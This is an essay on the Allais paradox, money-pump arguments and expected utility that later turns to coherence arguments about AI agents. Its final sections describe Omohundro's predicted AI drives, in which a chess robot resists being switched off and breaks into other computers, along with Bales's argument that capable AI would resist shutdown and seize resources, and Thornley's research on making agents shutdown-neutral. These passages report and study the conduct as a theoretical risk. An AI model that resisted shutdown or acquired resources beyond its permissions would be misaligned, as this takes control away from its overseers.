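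Lara Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes two worries about this strategy. One, which it credits to James Dreier, is that expected utility theory becomes trivial. If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, no set of choices can violate the theory. A commenter on the first post gave the extreme example of a utility function that prefers anything labeled "1A" to anything labeled "1B".

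John Broome raises the other worry. Expected utility theory requires preferences among all the gambles one could build from the outcomes, including some that are impossible. One of these would give "nothing, and regret at having turned down a sure $24,000" to someone who was never offered a sure $24,000.

Broome answers the first worry by distinguishing outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* has a similar rule, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The label "1A" fails this test because it is hard to see why anyone should care about it, while a painful feeling passes because it is reasonable to dislike pain.

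The case is less clear for someone who feels no pain but still cares about what might have been. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson have proposed a theory in which such preferences can be rational. A person may think that ending up with nothing is worse if they could have had a guaranteed prize, and this is enough to allow the Allais pattern. Gustafsson's reasoning about sunk costs counts against this view, since the missed $24,000 looks like a sunk cost once the die has landed. Someone who rejects his view of sunk costs can also reject this conclusion, so rules for describing outcomes don't settle the dispute without a prior view of what is worth caring about.

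### Distrust and time to plan

Some readers doubted that the gambles would be honest. Dagon had raised the social importance of guarantees, and Alan Crowe, a commenter on *Zut Allais!*, explained that people know they were cheated when someone breaks a promise, but can't tell bad luck from fraud when they lose a gamble. PK asked how a player could know that the host wouldn't simply announce a loss on 1B.

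Modest suspicion is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose a player trusts the host to pay a sure sum but sees a 10% chance of cheating on any roll. Gamble 1B is then worth 90% of $26,206, or $23,585, so 1A is better. The same suspicion reduces the values of 2A and 2B by the same proportion, so 2B stays ahead. With linear utility, any suspicion above 8.4% has this effect. Yudkowsky replied that if people assume odds other than the stated ones, they can make the answer anything they want. Distrust may well explain some people's answers, but it gives no reason to reject independence. It doesn't expose them to the switch game either, because setting the switch to B adds a roll, so a suspicious player would leave it at A.

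Yudkowsky was more impressed by an argument of his own in the comments on *Allais Malaise*. Someone certain to receive $24,000 in five years can borrow about $18,000 today at 6% interest and be confident of repaying it. The holder of 1B can't be equally confident, and neither 2A nor 2B would justify such a loan. He called the opportunity to plan ahead "by far the strongest argument" for treating the pattern as rational, and didn't remember hearing it before.

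Someone who cares only about average dollars could still prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. Suppose the prize arrives in a few years, and the winner wants to buy a house with it. Signing a contract now would save $3,000 if the money comes, but cost $100,000 if it doesn't. The holder of 1A signs, which makes 1A worth $27,000. The holder of 1B should not sign, because a 1/34 chance of losing $100,000 slightly outweighs a 33/34 chance of saving $3,000. 1B therefore stays at $26,206, which is less than 1A. A holder of 2A or 2B should not sign either, so 2B is still worth more than 2A, at $8,910 to $8,160.

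Economists had studied this effect long before 2008. Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1972 that a person who must make decisions before a gamble resolves may seem to violate expected utility if an observer looks only at the gambles. David Kreps and Evan Porteus analysed such preferences in 1979, and Mark Machina did so in 1984. The person in these models still maximises expected utility over complete plans, but seems to violate it because a description of the gamble leaves out the decisions that depend on it.

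The argument therefore defends some real choices that look like the Allais pattern, without defending a violation of independence. It also applies only when there is a delay, but the switch game pays out five minutes after noon. One reader of *Allais Malaise* thought that people imagine a delay anyway, because real payments often take time. Others saw a broader benefit in certainty. Relenzo, who plays card games, observed that experienced players prefer a card with a fixed effect to a random one with the same average, because they can plan around it. Audere added that every uncertain outcome makes a plan branch, and that working through the branches takes time and effort. These are good reasons for a habit of preferring certainty, but the habit helps little when there is nothing to plan.

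### Risk as a feature of the whole gamble

All these defences add something to the outcomes or change the odds. Allais himself instead thought that a person could reasonably care about how widely a gamble's possible results are spread, as well as their average utility. Buchak has developed a modern theory of this kind, mainly in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*.

Her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates it with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate more than a single cup, while the other enjoys every cup equally but strongly wants to be sure of at least one. Expected utility theory must represent both preferences by assigning less utility to the second cup than to the first, although only the first drinker values the second cup less.

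The entry also cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who maximise expected utility. If such a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Many people would refuse the first bet but accept the second for a large enough prize, so diminishing utility seems a poor explanation of their caution.

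Buchak adds a risk function, r, which determines how much weight a person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble with outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is:

U(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better) × [U(x₂) − U(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃) × [U(x₃) − U(x₂)]

The person starts from the utility they are sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, and unlikely ones count for very little.

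This function can produce the pattern in Allais's original gambles. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.5. In the first problem, the sure million is worth 1, while the risky option, with its 89% chance of $1 million and 10% chance of $5 million, is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5, or 0.985. In the second problem, an 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121 and a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.015. The person therefore takes the sure million in the first problem and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, as Allais expected. Under ordinary expected utility with the same numbers, the risky option in the first problem would be worth 1.04, so the person would choose it.

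The same function can't produce the pattern in Yudkowsky's gambles, which are a common-ratio version of the paradox. If U($0) is 0, taking 1A requires U($24,000) to exceed r(33/34) × U($27,000), and taking 2B requires r(0.33) × U($27,000) to exceed r(0.34) × U($24,000). If r(p) is p², or any other power of p, then r(0.33) equals r(0.34) × r(33/34). Dividing the second condition by r(0.34) then gives the opposite of the first, so someone with a power function must choose A both times or B both times.

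A risk function that treats certainty as special does produce the Allais pattern. Suppose r(p) is 0.9p for every probability below 1, and r(1) is 1. With linear utility, 1A is worth $24,000 and 1B is worth $23,585, while 2A is worth $7,344 and 2B is worth $8,019. These are the same figures as for the player who suspected a 10% chance of cheating, but this player trusts the host completely. In effect, this player gives 90% of the weight to the average result and 10% to the worst one. Smooth functions can also produce the pattern if they rise steeply enough near certainty.

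Buchak's theory therefore defends the Allais pattern itself, without attributing hidden feelings or suspicions to the player. But a player with this risk function who takes each choice as it comes is still open to the money pump and will pay both pennies.

Critics also object that such people will sometimes refuse free information. In the lock game, for example, this player would pay a penny to give up the chance to decide after learning how the first die landed. Someone who maximises expected utility never has a reason to pay to avoid free information in such a game. Buchak's defenders, like Allais's, can reply by rejecting decision-tree separability.

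### Whether people change their minds

If the Allais pattern were only a slip, people should abandon it once they understand the case against it. Leonard Savage did, after first giving answers that violated his own theory. He restated Allais's problem as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets and saw that 89 of them paid the same whichever option he took. He decided that those tickets shouldn't affect his choice and changed his answer. This reasoning uses his sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence and requires people to ignore any event in which both options give the same result.

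In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would find such reasoning persuasive. Participants answered a version of Allais's problem, read an argument for the answer they had not given, and then answered again. Violations of Savage's principle remained the most common response. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but *Who accepts Savage’s axiom now?* reports the same result from 147 people who had real incentives.

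Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a different result with a different method in 2022. They first asked participants which general rules, including independence, they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them an incentive to answer sincerely. The participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice conflicted with a rule they had picked, they could change the choice, drop the rule, or leave the conflict in place. Many participants wanted to follow the rules, and many of those changed their choices to fit.

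The order of the steps may partly explain the difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed independence in the abstract, before they saw that it conflicted with a choice they liked, and may have felt some pressure to keep to the rule they had just accepted. In the other two experiments, people saw the argument only after choosing, and may have felt a similar pressure to defend their choice. The people who kept to the Allais pattern after reading the case against it are the hardest to dismiss as merely confused, though that doesn't show they were right.

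## From the 2008 posts to coherence arguments about AI agents

People who understand the case against the Allais pattern sometimes keep it anyway. Some AI researchers expected machines to behave differently, because a machine that can rewrite its own program could remove any preference that left it worse off. Coherence arguments about AI are based on this idea. According to these arguments, an agent whose preferences break certain axioms will do worse by its own standards, so a competent agent will obey them. Yudkowsky's switch game later became an illustration of the argument, but Steve Omohundro had already publicly applied the reasoning to AI four months before the first post.

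### Omohundro's self-improving systems

Omohundro ran a company that was trying to build self-improving AI. In September 2007, he and Yudkowsky both spoke at a conference in San Francisco. Omohundro's talk, published as Omohundro (2007), *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, includes a version of the circular trip that *Zut Allais!* credits to him. The three cities in the talk's version are Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley.

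Von Neumann and his successors began with axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would obey any particular list of axioms, so he asked what it would lose by breaking them. He defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from the system's own point of view. According to the theorem he described, a system with no vulnerabilities must act as an expected utility maximiser. The theorem covers choices with known outcomes, known odds (such as roulette) and unknown odds (such as a horse race). The Allais gambles have known odds, a case he mentioned but did not work through.

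To illustrate why an AI would remove its vulnerabilities, Omohundro described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution would remove this weakness only if birds often met shiny bumpers. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would search for its weaknesses in advance, including ones nobody had yet exploited.

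The abstract of Omohundro (2007), *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, lists four "drives" that such systems would develop: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In a March 2008 talk, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he applied them to a chess-playing robot. He argued that the robot will resist being switched off, because it would then win no more games, and will try to break into other computers, because having more of them would help it win. In the earlier talk, he allowed that a system's main goals could override the drives, with some loss of efficiency.

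### The switch game after 2008

*The Allais Paradox* makes a similar general claim: "There is always a price for leaving the Bayesian Way." In a comment on *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky explained that under the "coherence proofs" for expected utility, a percentage point of probability counts the same anywhere on the scale, whether it raises a chance from 33% to 34% or from 99% to 100%.

Stuart Armstrong tried to reach a similar conclusion without independence, arguing that "expected utility sneaks in via aggregation." In *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009), he assumed that an agent has a utility function, doesn't seek risk for its own sake, and treats a gamble as nearly equivalent to its average when the results hardly vary. If the agent is offered n independent gambles, each with an average of β and a standard deviation of at most K, together they have an average of nβ and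 a standard deviation of at most K√n. The spread relative to the average is therefore at most K/(β√n), which shrinks toward zero as n grows. With enough gambles, the agent must accept nearly all of them.

With linear utility, a single play of 1B averages $26,206, with a standard deviation of about $4,560, or 17% of the average. The total from a hundred independent plays averages $2.62 million, with a standard deviation of under 2% of that. A hundred sure payments total $2.4 million, nearly five standard deviations below the gamble's average. An agent that expects many such choices therefore has a strong reason to take the gamble. But one commenter noticed that Armstrong's assumptions don't rule out the Allais pattern in a single pair of choices.

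Commenters also reopened the argument over the switch game. Silas, who thought the game proved nothing about the original choices, said that preferring B to A doesn't oblige anyone to trade A for B on demand. The people in the experiments never made those trades, and in his view they weren't irrational until they did. tommccabe replied that a preference has to show up in choices, and asked whether someone who always picks candy could claim to prefer torture. The difference between being exploitable and being exploited matters for AI too.

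Yudkowsky took the game into a discussion of AI in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay about why anyone should expect an advanced AI to look like an expected utility maximiser. He changed the gambles again:

- 1A: $1 million for certain.
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

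A coin replaces the hundred-sided die, but the switch and the pennies work as before. The rule for choosing consistently is also simpler: a person takes B both times if the extra $4 million would improve their life at least one-ninth as much as the first million, and otherwise takes A both times.

The essay calls paying the two pennies a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, leaving the switch alone) does strictly better. As in the 2008 version, only a myopic player loses both pennies. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his examples are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist."

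For the real proof, Yudkowsky points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, it shows that any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian reasoning from some starting beliefs or performs worse than a rule that does. But Wald's framework scores each rule by its average loss wherever the odds are known. Allais rejected that way of scoring gambles, so the theorem does little to refute him.

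Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI is more cautious than the essay's title suggests. He compares an AI to a hospital administrator trying only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. The administrator may never put a price on a life, but unless his spending implies a single price per life, he could save more people by moving money around. Similarly, an AI need not contain an explicit utility function. If it is much more capable than we are, and we can't catch it wasting what it values, it will look to us approximately like an expected utility maximiser. It might still be wasting what it values in ways too subtle for us to detect.

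### The argument in four steps

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, traces the argument to Omohundro and to Yudkowsky's later essay. Together with Omohundro's predictions about drives, it runs as follows:

1. An agent whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility can be exploited.
2. A capable AI will be trained, or will change itself, so that nobody can exploit it.
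3. A capable AI will therefore behave as if it maximises expected utility.
4. An AI that maximises expected utility will tend to pursue its goals in dangerous ways, for instance by resisting shutdown and seizing resources.

The third step follows from the two before it, so critics have concentrated on the others.

### Whether breaking an axiom makes an agent exploitable

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem establishes the first step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he collects statements of the claim he rejects, beginning with a sentence from the Allais section of Yudkowsky's essay. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents who satisfy its axioms, and money-pump arguments about agents who violate them need extra premises such as decision-tree separability.

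Thornley's main target is completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a collector can't rank a landscape against a portrait, and still can't when a dollar is added to the landscape. If the collector were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make the landscape preferable. An exploiter could offer the collector the portrait in exchange for the landscape and a dollar, and then offer the landscape alone in exchange for the portrait. Neither swap goes against the collector's preferences, but a collector who accepts both loses a dollar.

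The collector can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option they already turned down. Having given up the landscape and a dollar, they keep the portrait rather than accept the landscape alone. The collector has no preference between the two paintings, so unlike a resolute player in the lock game, they never have to act against a present preference. But the rule makes past options matter, which violates separability.

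In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that there is a compelling money pump for completeness too. John Wentworth and David Lorell reply differently in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences can often expect to gain by committing in advance to trades it would otherwise refuse, and that enough of these commitments would make its preferences complete. If so, an agent that can change itself might not keep its incomplete preferences, even if no one could exploit them.

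*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) attacks independence directly. It defends the Allais pattern through resolute choice, and concludes that expected utility theory is a bad description of people, AI systems and any future superintelligence. Thornley objected in the comments that the post had not dealt with the case against resolute choice, and recommended Gustafsson's discussion. He also disputed the post's claim that sophisticated choice is safe from money pumps, and the writer added a correction.

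Part of the post's case comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme that ranks strategies by how fast they make wealth grow over time. Suppose a bet multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Average wealth rises by 5% a round, but someone who keeps playing will almost certainly lose money, at a long-run rate of about 5% a round. The writer objects that Armstrong's result assumes gains add up, whereas investment gains compound.

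The point about compounding is sound, but it isn't an argument against independence. The recommended policy for bets like this one is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which is a form of expected utility. A person who follows this policy chooses A both times or B both times in Yudkowsky's gambles. Armstrong's theorem can also cover this case, since the logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition.

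Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, made a stronger argument in a 2022 comment. He observed that the usual arguments for utility assume an agent stops caring about what would have happened if an observation had gone the other way. "Updateless" decision theories drop this assumption. An updateless agent chooses a complete policy in advance by evaluating it across every way events could turn out. In the switch game, it could decide on B before noon and have no reason to reconsider after the die roll.

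This weakens the money-pump argument for independence, at least against an AI built to choose this way. It doesn't show that the AI would have Allais preferences. An updateless agent can rank whole policies by expected utility, and it will then still choose between 2A and 2B as independence requires.

### Whether a capable AI will avoid exploitation

Bales concludes that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails. One difficulty is that exploitable preferences do an agent no harm unless someone exploits them. Omohundro himself wrote that an AI would remove its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources. Finding every inconsistency in a large set of preferences could take a lot of computation, while a particular exploit may never occur.

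But an exploiter could charge much more than the pennies in the switch game. A player who gives every chance below certainty nine-tenths of its normal weight values 2B at $675 more than 2A, and 1A at $415 more than 1B. An exploiter could therefore charge this player nearly $1,090 for the two moves of the switch. In a market full of capable traders, someone would probably soon notice a weakness that large.

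Training is less thorough than the self-examination Omohundro imagined. It can correct an AI only for losses that happen during training, just as evolution could correct the bird's behavior only if shiny bumpers were common in its environment. A system could come out of training with preferences that are consistent in common situations and badly inconsistent in rare ones. Omohundro's reasoning would apply with more force if the system then set about improving itself and wanted to become more consistent.

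*AI prediction case study 5*, a critical examination of Omohundro's claims, notes that people seldom try to become more rational and sometimes deliberately avoid it. Its example is the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. A commenter replied that the warning protected a belief from education, and that this probably depended on peculiarities of the evolved human mind. Human reluctance is therefore weak evidence about machines, though the reply gives no reason to expect machines to want to become more rational.

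### From expected utility to dangerous goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted for the sake of argument that an AI would maximise expected utility and asked what would follow. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what it does, and 0 to all others. Under that kind of function, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility, and it has no use for more resources.

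Two commenters on *The Allais Paradox* had touched on this in 2008. One, peco, came up with the utility function that prefers anything labeled "1A". The other, Z. M. Davis, accepted that a strange enough utility function can make anything rational, but asked why people who understood the money pump would want to defend their choices that way.

Shah's construction also fits the player who pays both pennies. If the most valuable history is the one in which the player pays twice, the payments are no loss. But if utility can depend on anything, every agent maximises it, and we learn nothing from the coherence argument about whether an AI will seize resources. Maximising utility could well be dangerous if it depends only on things like money or chess victories, but then someone has to show that the AI cares about such things.

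A natural reply is that nobody will build a twitching robot, because developers want systems that get things done and train them on results. An AI trained this way may well care about outcomes in the world, and Omohundro's point about the usefulness of resources then applies. This argument for the fourth step is plausible, but it relies mainly on facts about training and what developers want, and little on coherence.

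### Tests on models and agents designed to break an axiom

Researchers can now ask AI models for their preferences directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500, and fitted a utility function to the choices. Larger models were more consistent, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the probability-weighted average of the values they gave the outcomes, as expected utility requires.

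These results support the prediction that more capable systems become more coherent, at least in their stated preferences. They are less informative about the two axioms in dispute. A forced choice always produces an answer, so it can hide the kind of gap Thornley describes. A good average fit across many lotteries could also hide a special weight on certainty, which only matched pairs like 1A/1B and 2A/2B would isolate. None of this shows whether a model would pay to act on its stated preferences.

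In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. An AI resists shutdown because it prefers a longer run to a shorter one. He suggests training agents to have no preference between futures in which they shut down at different times, while still preferring better results to worse ones when the shutdown time is the same. Like the collector with the two paintings, such an agent wouldn't give up even a little to swap one shutdown time for another.

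Thornley and colleagues have tried this on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid world. They reduced an agent's reward when it kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random and still collected coins effectively within each run. The agents couldn't rewrite themselves, so the experiment doesn't test Wentworth and Lorell's argument. If an agent can gain by filling the gaps in its preferences, a more capable one might remove the feature that makes it willing to be switched off.
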